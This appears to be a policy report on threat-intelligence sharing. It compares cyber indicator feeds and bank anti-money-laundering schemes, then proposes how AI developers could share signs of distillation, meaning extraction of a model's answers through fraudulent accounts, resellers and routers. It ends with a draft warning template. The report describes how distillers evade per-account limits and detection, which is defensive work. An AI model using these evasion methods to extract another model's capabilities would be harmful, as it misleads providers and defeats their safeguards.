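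A company that loaded only the first batch of indicators for PaperCut would have missed 11 of the 18 and kept blocking addresses after attackers had abandoned them. In a survey cited in the paper, only 52 per cent of respondents were satisfied with how promptly intelligence arrived, and 46 per cent were unhappy that providers failed to remove expired indicators.

These delays are much longer than the hours a bank might lose while a lawyer approves a report. A faster centre can't help its members if nobody has identified the attacker's addresses yet. For new attacks, it may be more useful to share a description of the method before anyone has a list of addresses.

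The study covers only six flaws, too few to establish a general pattern, and several of its authors work for Centripetal Networks, a security company. The percentages are shares of the indicators that the providers eventually published, so they leave out any that nobody found. The study measured publication times from the announcement of each flaw, not from the attacks themselves. Some addresses may already have been in the feeds for other reasons, without a label linking them to the flaw.

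Timeliness also depends on the kind of indicator. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) compared when indicators appeared on Twitter and on specialist services. VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning, was the earliest source for 97.2 per cent of file hashes, but Twitter users posted a few malicious network addresses and domains before VirusTotal had them.

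### The Multi-State ISAC loses its federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves US state and local governments, including school districts, hospitals and police departments. It sends alerts about ransomware, shares indicators from intrusions and recommends defences. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal subsidies let MS-ISAC offer free membership for more than 20 years.

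In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut to the MS-ISAC's funding. The centre carried on with emergency funding until the end of September, when CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The MS-ISAC then began charging for membership.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, about 70 per cent fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Its members then included 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined on their own, and 2,895 local bodies whose states had paid for them.

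Divided among the original members, $10 million is only about $540 each, but many local governments had already set their budgets, and some struggle to pay for water and emergency services. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what the state's technology agency called "a shared operating picture". Connecticut found the money but wasn't sure it could continue.

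Members had reasons besides price to leave. Kentucky reviewed its own cybersecurity programmes and decided that membership was not an effective return on investment. The centre has also begun removing local governments that have neither cancelled nor paid, starting with those that use few of its services. Some of the 18,574 members therefore made little use of its services, so the fall in membership overstates the fall in activity.

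Counts of the states that have stayed vary with the type of membership. In February 2026, Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) listed 16 states and territories, including Vermont and Washington, D.C., that were paying dues or about to, and another eight states that had bought services for state agencies only. Yet the Center for Internet Security's *Vermont Becomes the 13th State to Purchase MS-ISAC Membership* (2026) came out in late July, a month after the center, which operates the MS-ISAC, had given Cybersecurity Dive a total of 21 member states. These discrepancies do not change the scale of the loss, but they make small changes in the figures hard to interpret.

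The operator has absorbed part of the cost, spending roughly $1 million a month to subsidise the MS-ISAC in 2025. It still gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. It has also cut staff and automated some of their work. New members now use an online portal by themselves instead of being welcomed by an employee.

The effect of the funding cuts on the centre's warnings is harder to judge. The Center for Internet Security, which operates the centre, calls it "minimal overall" and in some respects positive in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. The operator's chief executive, John Gilligan, told Cybersecurity Dive that the threat information was as good as before. The centre still collects data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and from nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, with only slight declines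 as members have left.

The claim is plausible, although Gilligan's organisation is trying to sell memberships and so has an incentive to be reassuring. The centre can lose thousands of members who contributed little data and still see most of the attacks it saw before. The local governments that have left lose more. They no longer receive the warnings, and they may find cyber insurance harder to afford, since insurers consider membership. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume the funding.

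## How banks share suspicions about customers

A fake login page has no legitimate use, so a bank can block one without hurting anybody. Money launderers are harder to block because they are the bank's own customers. They move the proceeds of crime through ordinary accounts until the money looks like legitimate income. A bank that notices unusual activity often has only a suspicion about a customer who has passed the identity checks and pays the usual fees.

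Distillation poses the same difficulty. A distiller buys the same service as other customers, through accounts that look legitimate, and only the later use of the answers makes it an attack. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about such an account, it would be passing on a suspicion about a customer. Malware sharing offers little guidance on how to do that fairly, but US banks have shared suspicions about customers for more than twenty years.

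Launderers also spread their transactions across several banks. Suppose a gang opens accounts at three banks in the names of three shell companies, which exist only on paper. The first company collects money from fraud victims and pays it to the second as "consulting fees". The second lends it to the third, which buys a flat. Each bank sees a small firm with plausible invoices, and only someone who could see all three accounts would notice that the money never stays anywhere for more than a day. Lawrence Wong, chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), described this risk of criminals exploiting "information silos" in a parliamentary reply (MAS, 2024).

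Some customers leave too little trace for anyone to notice. Staff of the 9/11 Commission studied the hijackers' bank accounts and found only "minor blips", which gave the banks no clue about the planned attacks. The staff concluded that suspicious activity reports work for money laundering but are less useful against terrorist financing. Distillation is probably more like laundering, since training a model usually takes many answers, and requesting that many leaves a pattern. A distiller who needed only a few thousand answers would be much harder to spot.

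### Names from investigators

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, signed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, lets investigators ask thousands of US financial institutions at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. An agency sends the name to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence, and certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. Every two weeks FinCEN posts new names on a secure website, with addresses and other identifying details.

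The institutions must search their records for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and for transactions outside any account in the past six months. They have two weeks to report a match, and they do not reply if they find nothing. A match is only a lead (FinCEN, 2025). Investigators who want the suspect's bank statements still need a subpoena or another legal order.

In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 people and organisations, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Institutions reported 64,259 matches, about nine per name. From 2002 to late June 2026, the programme handled 9,091 requests, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026).

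It is less clear what the matches led to. FDIC (2004), the US deposit insurer, gives early figures that appear to cover these requests: 407 grand jury subpoenas and 11 search warrants, but only three indictments. Financial cases take years, so more indictments may have followed. More recently, 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards had used section 314(a). Agencies nominated the cases they were proudest of, so these show that the requests can help but not how often they do.

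### Suspicions between banks

Section 314(b) lets financial institutions voluntarily share suspicions with each other without waiting for an investigator. eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* limits this to the kinds of institution that US law requires to run an anti-money-laundering programme. An institution must register with FinCEN every year and, before it shares anything, take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has registered too. FinCEN provides a list for checking this.

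The recipient must keep the information secure and may use it for only three purposes:

- to identify money laundering or terrorist activity and, where appropriate, report it;
- to decide whether to open or keep an account, or carry out a transaction;
- to comply with the anti-money-laundering rules.

In return, both institutions get a safe harbour from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer about it. An institution that fails to register, check its partner or protect the information loses the safe harbour. The risk of lawsuits therefore gives a bank a strong reason to follow the rules even if no regulator is watching.

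In the example above, the first bank could ask the second what the "consulting" company does and where its money goes. If the second bank had never heard of the company, the first could still send a warning in case the gang applied for an account there later.

For years, banks hesitated to share information about fraud this way because the rule mentions only money laundering and terrorist activity. FinCEN addressed this in a June 2026 fact sheet, which replaced the 2020 version (FinCEN, *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*). McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that money laundering means handling the proceeds of certain crimes, including fraud, so a bank can share information if it suspects fraud. The bank does not have to identify the laundered money. It can also share in real time, in any format, and about attempted as well as completed transactions.

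The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave examples of what banks may share, including IP addresses, several accounts with the same or similar identifying information, and logins from places far apart. An AI company looking for a distillation network would want much the same information.

The guidance partly reflected what banks were already doing. Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reports that by FinCEN's count, less than half of the information banks share under the programme concerns money laundering or terrorist financing, and most of it concerns fraud. But the guidance is a fact sheet and lacks the force of law. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN now at the consultancy K2 Integrity, thought its reasoning should still reassure banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, nevertheless wanted Congress to write the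 protection into law, according to Pape (2026) in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*.

### Keeping reports secret

US banks must also file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when they suspect certain crimes. A bank cannot reveal that such a report exists, even to another bank under section 314(b). The first bank in the example may describe the payments to the second but may not say that it has reported them. McDermott notes an exception that lets banks that file a report jointly discuss its contents with each other.

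The secrecy keeps suspects from learning that the authorities know about them. It also means the second bank cannot tell whether the first thought the matter serious enough to report.

Sharing a warning can also create a duty, because a recipient subject to the reporting rules must file its own report if the warning gives it reason to suspect money laundering. Banks are probably more willing to accept this duty than AI companies would be, because they already have to report suspicious activity they find themselves.

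More than 7,200 institutions had registered under section 314(b) in the 2025 fiscal year, but only about 1,690 mentioned it in a suspicious activity report. About 65,480 reports mentioned it, or 1.4 per cent of the 4.8 million filed. Only about 80 of those reports concerned terrorism. These figures probably understate how much institutions use the programme, since a conversation that clears a customer may produce no report. They also cannot show how many of the reports banks would have filed anyway.

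### Britain: investigators and banks in one room

Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) started in 2015 and is part of the National Crime Agency. Its members include large banks, the financial regulator and several law-enforcement bodies. An investigator briefs vetted bank staff on a live case, and the staff search their banks' records and report what they find. The staff can ask questions, so the investigator can explain how a suspected network operates, which they could not learn from a list of names. Members also study new laundering methods together and write alerts for the rest of the industry.

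The taskforce relies on a law that lets companies give the agency information it needs for its work without breaching their duty of confidentiality. By the agency's own count, the taskforce has supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. Some of those investigations would presumably have succeeded without the taskforce.

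JMLIT works best for a small number of serious cases, because meetings take up senior people's time. An AI centre could use the same arrangement for the largest distillation campaigns, but it could not hold a meeting about every suspicious account.

### Singapore: request, provide and alert

MAS launched a platform called COSMIC on 1 April 2024. Six large banks use it: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citibank and HSBC. COSMIC covers the risks of misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons of mass destruction. Banks may share information only about customers whose warning signs meet set thresholds, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*.

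The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners describes three ways to share, each of which requires the bank to explain its concerns.

| Step | What the bank does | Who learns of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks another bank about a customer | The bank it asks |
| Provide | Volunteers information to another bank | The bank it tells |
| Alert | Puts the customer on a watchlist | All participating banks, which check the list against current and prospective customers |

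A bank needs stronger grounds for an alert than for a request. In the shell-company example, the first bank might start by asking the second about the "consulting fees". If the answer made it more suspicious, it could send what it knew to the third bank. It would place an alert only once it had a serious case, so a weak suspicion reaches one other bank instead of five. When a significant network starts to appear across several banks, COSMIC automatically refers it to MAS for further analysis.

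In the first year, the banks filed an additional 461 suspicious transaction reports involving S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion), according to the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The banks also closed 1,152 suspicious accounts and placed 91 more customers under closer monitoring because their behaviour did not yet justify a report. Sun (2026), in *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, adds that the platform led to the detection of two suspicious networks.

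The banks achieved this while sharing was voluntary. MAS planned from the start to make sharing mandatory in higher-risk cases, as Rahmat Lim & Partners explain, but had not done so by the time of FATF's evaluation. MAS now plans to add more banks and cover more kinds of crime within two years, Fintech News Singapore reports.

### The Netherlands: pooling payments before anyone is suspected

Five Dutch banks (ING, ABN AMRO, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to analyse their customers' payments together. Under the other schemes, a bank or investigator has to suspect somebody before sharing begins. TMNL was instead supposed to find suspicious patterns that no single bank could see, such as money moving in a circle through accounts at four of the banks.

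The banks founded TMNL before they had all the legal powers they wanted. They expected an amendment to Dutch law that would allow collective monitoring, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2020). The government had already consulted on a bill that would have let institutions exchange details of all transactions and lifted a ban on outsourcing their monitoring. ACAMS, an association for financial-crime specialists, reported that the bill would give TMNL firmer legal footing on privacy. The central bank, the ministries of finance and justice, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit all supported the project.

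But the European Union then agreed its own anti-money-laundering regulation, which allows partnerships to share information mainly about higher-risk customers, whereas TMNL had to look through ordinary customers' payments to find the suspicious ones. A Dutch newspaper revealed the conflict in February 2024, as Mondaq recounts. TMNL at first tried to adapt, and The Paypers described its plan to apply its technology to a smaller set of information, with more privacy for customers. In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down TMNL's operations because its current model was incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

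The Dutch financial intelligence unit thought TMNL was being wound down too soon, according to O'Donoghue's *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL* (2024). This was a reasonable objection, since the regulation does not apply until July 2027, but the banks would have been spending money on a system they expected to have to switch off or rebuild. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) is more hopeful about the new rules and argues that they leave room for other partnerships. Projective is a consultancy and may hope to advise on them.

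TMNL is the most relevant warning for AI companies that want to pool all their users' prompts and search them for distillers. It examined people nobody suspected, and a change in the law ended it even though the central bank and two ministries backed it. Banks share far less information through COSMIC, which is expanding.

### Customers who lose their accounts

A mistaken warning about a web address is usually easy to correct, but one about a customer can leave a small business unable to pay its staff. Banks close accounts for suspected financial crime even without a sharing scheme. DNB, the Dutch central bank, found that the four largest retail banks ended their relationships with 7,700 customers in 2021 because of money-laundering or terrorist-financing risks. Neither that figure nor COSMIC's 1,152 closures shows how many customers were innocent.

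Sharing can make a mistake worse. Suppose one bank wrongly suspects a restaurant that takes a lot of cash, and warns a second bank, which closes the restaurant's account to be safe. A third bank may then treat the two banks' concerns as independent evidence, although both come from the first bank's mistake. Under US rules, none of the three has to tell the owner about the warning, so the owner may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

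Singapore's rules are meant to prevent this. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, banks should check other sources instead of relying on COSMIC alone, ensure that what they share is accurate, and let customers explain their behaviour. A MAS spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that legitimate transactions should not trigger sharing. But MAS advises against telling customers that they are on the list, because criminals could then cover their tracks.

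Both rules are reasonable, but together they mean that customers who can answer a bank's questions still cannot dispute an accusation they don't know about. An independent reviewer who could see the watchlist and remove names would help without alerting criminals. MAS says it will weigh wider sharing against the risk of "undue de-risking", where banks drop customers to avoid risk instead of assessing them properly.

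### Too many reports

A US bank that fails to report a launderer can face a large fine, but it risks much less by reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, including one against TD Bank. Banks therefore have good reason to report customers when in doubt. The number of suspicious activity reports filed each year rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4 per cent of reports.

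FinCEN responds that investigators use reports without contacting the bank that filed them. Authorised users and agencies searched its data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, searched it in 94 per cent of their cases. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91 per cent called the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

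Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations that the IRS unit opened that year began with a report from a financial institution or other filer, although 88.6 per cent had such a report on the main suspect. The reports mostly seem to help investigators who already have a name. That is still useful, but they can do it even if many of the millions filed accuse the wrong person.

An AI centre could have the same problem even without fines. If its members had to contribute a minimum number of warnings, the easiest way to comply would be to report doubtful accounts.

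### Whether crime fell

Arrests, reports and closed accounts measure activity, but they don't show whether criminals launder less money, and nobody knows how much they launder. FATF praised Singapore's cooperation but called fraud the country's most prominent laundering threat. It found that the authorities had opened more than 11,000 laundering investigations in five years, but these were mostly into small cases and had limited impact on the transnational groups behind them.

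Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, defended the system to a Senate committee. He argued that criminals would not work so hard on new ways to move their money if it were failing. This is a fair argument that the controls make laundering harder, but it does not show that the total amount laundered fell, because a gang that found a new route could launder as much as before.

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which works with foreign counterparts to recover money stolen in online crime, has a clearer result. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to the programme. Its partners froze half of the money and returned $95.5 million, about a quarter of the total. The recoveries do not prove that crime fell either.

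### What would carry over to AI companies

The conditions in section 314(b) would suit an AI centre well. Members could agree to share only with verified participants, to use a warning only to investigate an account or decide whether to serve it, and to lose access if they break the rules. A contract could cover much of this, but protection from lawsuits by third parties would need legislation.

COSMIC's three steps would also work for AI companies. If Google had a weak suspicion about an account, it could ask Anthropic whether it had seen the same payment card, and warn every member only if the evidence grew stronger. Each warning should record where the suspicion started, so that no company counts the same evidence twice. A company that receives a warning should check its own traffic before it bans anyone.

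Names would be much less useful to AI companies than to banks. US banks must by law verify their customers' identities, so a name from an investigator has a good chance of matching a record. An AI company may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. A distiller in a blocked region may also buy access from a transfer station, a grey-market reseller whose name appears on the account instead. An AI version of section 314(a) would have to search for payment details, network addresses and patterns of prompts.

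AI companies also lack the shared records that banks have. When money moves from one bank to another, both banks record the transfer. A distiller's questions to Claude and GPT never pass between the two companies, so nothing connects the two sets of questions unless the distiller reuses an account detail or a prompt. But an AI company can see what its customers ask and how the model answers. This is better evidence of their purpose than the amount and date of a payment, though it is also far more private.

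Banks have a regulator that keeps the list of participants, receives their reports and punishes failures. AI companies have no such regulator for distillation. A bank can also sometimes freeze stolen money days after it leaves an account, but an AI company cannot recover answers that a competitor has already copied from its model. Closing the competitor's account only prevents it from collecting more. A slow warning would therefore be less useful to an AI company than to a bank, unless the distiller was still copying another member's model.

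Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account. However, there are only a few leading AI developers, and some businesses have built products on a model from one of them. If those developers all acted on the same mistaken warning, such a business might have no comparable model to switch to.

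## Deciding which signs of distillation to share

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting answers from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven exchanges a day, which plenty of honest customers exceed.

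A limit on each account would therefore have done little to stop the distillers. If Anthropic had cut off every account after 300 exchanges, they would have needed about 53,000 accounts to collect the same number of answers. They would have paid more for accounts, but the limit would also have cut off many paying customers.

Limiting the amount of text might work slightly better. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is roughly 6 to 17 million tokens per account, but a programmer who leaves an AI agent working on a large project can also use millions.

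Usage also varied widely around the average. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A limit could catch accounts like these. The other two companies' accounts averaged roughly 560.

OpenAI later faced a campaign that no practical limit on prompts per user would have stopped. On 24 and 25 July 2026, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern, an average of four prompts per user, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign.

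A list of unusually heavy users would have missed nearly all of these people. Other companies need warnings that help them connect accounts that look ordinary on their own.

### What the accusers have made public

Anthropic has explained the most about how it identified the companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched that company's public product plans. The case is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic published none of the underlying records.

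In June, Anthropic said Alibaba had used fake accounts and innocuous-looking interactions to extract Claude's abilities, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. The alleged 28 million responses, a figure from the headline of eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, exceed the total from the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation, according to a news story from the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

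OpenAI has published less evidence. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons". OpenAI did share information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, and said other companies' models had the same weakness. A warning like that can help developers that have never seen the accounts fix the weakness before anyone exploits it.

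Google has not named anyone behind the extraction attempts it has reported. Hultquist (2026), chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that extraction attempts are rising and that he expects them to spread from the leading developers to other companies that offer models to the public. CNAS cites Google's report of one campaign with more than 100,000 prompts.

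The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026 discloses more than any of the companies has. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the US government's most detailed public account of distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They list the US models that each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

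But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know this, and some of the dates do not fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, partly to train R1, which came out in early 2025. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not release until August and September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, but a company would need a date for each observation to search its own logs.

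The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed reported them. When Alibaba dismissed some US claims as having "no basis in fact or law", it was objecting to its listing as a Chinese military company, not to accusations of distillation, according to eWeek. When the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

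The accusers' accounts support each other to some extent. Just Security notes that OpenAI gave a congressional committee a similar description of DeepSeek's methods. However, the developers compete with the companies they accuse, and the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so the advisory can't be treated as fully independent confirmation.

### Four kinds of sign

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds: the prompts, the customer's apparent identity, the network the requests come from, and the customer's behaviour over time. These kinds differ in how quickly they go out of date and how much they reveal about honest customers, so a centre needs separate rules for each.

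Prompts are the best evidence of what a customer is trying to do. A distiller may ask a model to produce training examples, write out its reasoning, clean up data or grade another model's answers. Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude to grade answers and to write censorship-safe versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders. Prompts are also hard to hide, because they have to reach the model even if a reseller disguises the customer and the route. A pattern of prompts probably stays useful for weeks, until the distiller rewords the prompts or targets another skill.

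Honest customers can produce the same patterns. A popular coding tool may attach identical instructions to every request, so thousands of strangers seem to be working together. A university that tests models will send long runs of exam questions. Prompts are also the most sensitive sign, because people paste contracts, medical histories and unreleased code into them. Members should share only a description of the pattern, or a scrambled version of the prompts that others can compare with their own.

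Identity signs include email addresses, payment cards, billing addresses and account age. They can link accounts very precisely. According to Just Security, however, distillers replaced banned accounts within hours, so email addresses quickly go out of date. A payment card stays useful for longer if the distiller keeps using it.

Members need strict rules for sharing signs that identify people, such as the name on an account, because these are personal data and may point to a victim. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its cloud. A warning about those credentials would have pointed to the customers they were stolen from. The sign-up route is a useful exception. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it could warn others about this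 without identifying anyone.

Network signs show where a request came from: its internet address, whether that address belongs to a home or a company, and whether the location fits the account's billing details. They help show that separate accounts share equipment, but they are weak evidence on their own. Resellers route traffic through cloud servers and home connections that honest people also use, and they replace blocked addresses faster than defenders can update their lists, so an address may be useless after a few days. Addresses are also moderately sensitive, since they can sometimes identify a household.

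Behaviour is how an account acts over time. CyberInsider lists warning signs from the advisory, including new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, and consumer subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business. A distiller may also switch to a new model soon after its release, as MiniMax did within 24 hours.

Behavioural signs of distillation, such as running jobs overnight or trying a new model on the day of release, should stay useful for months, because a distiller needs a lot of answers and usually wants them soon. But honest start-ups do these things too. Sharing these signs reveals little about individuals if a company describes a whole group of accounts. A rival could still use exact volumes to work out how much business the company does, so a rough range is better.

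All these signs stop being useful sooner if they are made public. The agencies released their advisory without restriction, so distillers can read it too. Some distillers already check whether a provider has deliberately made its answers worse. A centre can publish general advice, but it should share exact thresholds and detection methods only with its members.

### How many flags would be wrong

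Developers already use software to flag suspicious requests. Sending every flag to the centre would be a mistake, even if the software were very accurate.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's filters below 0.1 per cent. Suppose the filters flag 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, and 100 requests in every million come from distillers. Out of a million requests, the filters would flag about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if they also caught all 100 from distillers, about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong.

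When one company flags accounts by mistake, the damage is limited to some refused requests, though customers may still have to pay for them. Sharing every flag would spread the damage to the other developers. A member should therefore look for a second kind of sign before it sends a warning, such as a payment card shared by the flagged accounts, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

The filters may be worth the errors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. That figure presumably leaves out distillation that Anthropic failed to detect. If the reduction is real, distillers have more reason to try GPT or Gemini, which makes Anthropic's warnings more valuable to OpenAI and Google.

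### Who sees which signs

Each company between the distiller and the model can hide some signs of distillation from the next. These companies also have very different reasons to care about distillation.

A developer that sells directly to customers sees almost everything: their prompts, accounts, network addresses and behaviour. It also has the strongest reason to act against distillation, because its business depends on having better models than its competitors, and the revenue from a distiller's account is small by comparison.

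Cloud providers see just as much when they sell access to a developer's model, but the developer may see little or nothing. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends prompts to Amazon, not to Anthropic. CNAS points out that Amazon guarantees inputs and outputs "are not shared with any model providers". Businesses may choose the cloud because of that promise, and Amazon cannot secretly make an exception for customers it suspects.

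One solution is for the developer to send a warning to the cloud provider instead of asking for customers' prompts. Anthropic could describe a suspicious pattern to Amazon, which could search for it and reply with a rough count, so no prompt would leave Amazon. Privacy promises may still restrict what a provider's own staff can do with customer data, so the provider should check its contracts before agreeing to such searches.

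Cloud providers also have less reason than developers to look for distillation, because they earn money from every customer and do not need any particular developer to stay ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their platforms. CNAS adds that the contracts between clouds and developers can leave it unclear which company is responsible for stopping a campaign. An AI centre could settle this by asking each pair of companies to name which of them will respond to a warning.

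Routers, which pass requests to many models through one connection, make distillers harder to trace. A router such as OpenRouter can send requests under its own credentials and from its own network, so a distiller's request looks to OpenAI like any other request from the router. The company running the router knows which customer sent the request but has no obligation to tell anyone, and it makes more money by handling more requests. Developers have some leverage, since a router without access to leading US models would lose much of its appeal.

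A distiller can also run free routing software, such as LiteLLM, on its own computers. Then there is no separate company to ask.

Transfer stations, the grey-market resellers, have a strong incentive not to help detect distillation because they sell anonymity, even though some can see their customers' prompts and network addresses. One of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Transfer stations also mix distillation with translation, coding and other everyday requests, which makes an account's behaviour much harder to interpret.

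Defenders can still study transfer stations from outside. The CNAS researchers scanned the internet for two programs that many stations use, and found unusually high concentrations in Hong Kong and Singapore. They also found shops openly selling access on Chinese marketplaces, where the top reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales. A centre's own staff could do this kind of research without any member's customer data.

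### One campaign, three companies

In an invented example, a distiller wants 600,000 examples of old banking software rewritten in a modern programming language. It spends ten days collecting them from Claude and GPT through three companies.

| | Anthropic, selling Claude directly | Amazon, selling Claude through its cloud | OpenAI, selling GPT directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 240,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
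| Accounts | 3,000 new personal accounts | 40 business accounts | One router's account |
| Requests per account per day | 8 | 500 | Unknown, because the router hides its customers |
| Other signs | Similar wording; 60 accounts share a payment card | Activity day and night; five accounts use the same card as the 60 at Anthropic | The same wording as at Anthropic |
| Likely explanation, seen alone | Possible distillation | Busy software companies | A popular app that uses the router |

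Only Anthropic has much reason to be suspicious. Amazon sees forty good customers and does not know that one of their payment cards matters. OpenAI cannot tell whether it is looking at one customer or ten thousand.

Together, the companies would see 600,000 requests for the same narrow task, all beginning within a day of each other. The card links Anthropic's accounts to Amazon's, and the wording links them to OpenAI's. Amazon could also check for the wording if its contracts allow.

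The requests might still have an innocent explanation. Perhaps thousands of programmers are trying a newly released free tool for modernising bank software. The shared card makes that unlikely at Anthropic and Amazon, since strangers do not usually pay with the same card. The link to OpenAI is weaker because it depends only on wording and timing. The router could settle this by checking whether the 160,000 requests came from one customer.

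Anthropic can start this process by sending a small record: scrambled forms of the card number and the shared wording, plus the dates of the campaign. It does not need to send names, prompts or answers. If it sent only the scrambled card number, OpenAI would find nothing, because OpenAI sees only the router's payment details. If it sent only the scrambled wording, all three companies might end up investigating the free tool. The dates let the others search ten days of logs instead of a year's.

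### A draft template

The template below adds the information a recipient needs to judge that record. The example is the warning Anthropic might send on 13 March, the day after the invented campaign ends.

| Field | What the sender enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A number that later messages can cite | 0147 |
| Indicators | The signs to search for, in scrambled form if they are sensitive | One payment card; one pattern of wording |
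| Kind of sign | Prompt, identity, network or behaviour | Identity and prompt |
| First and last seen | Dates for each indicator | 3 March to 12 March, for both |
| Scale | Ranges, not exact figures | 1,000 to 5,000 accounts; 100,000 to 500,000 requests |
| Access route | Direct, cloud or router | Direct |
| Origin | The sender's own traffic, or the reference of an earlier warning | Own traffic |
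| Innocent explanations | What the sender checked and what it found | No known tool uses this wording; the card does not belong to a known reseller |
| Confidence that this is distillation | Low, medium or high | Medium |
| Suspected company | Blank unless the sender can give evidence | Blank |
| Requested action | Search, watch or consider blocking | Search, and reply with a rough count |
| Sharing label | A Traffic Light Protocol label | AMBER |
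| Expiry | A date for each indicator | Card: 11 April; wording: 11 May |

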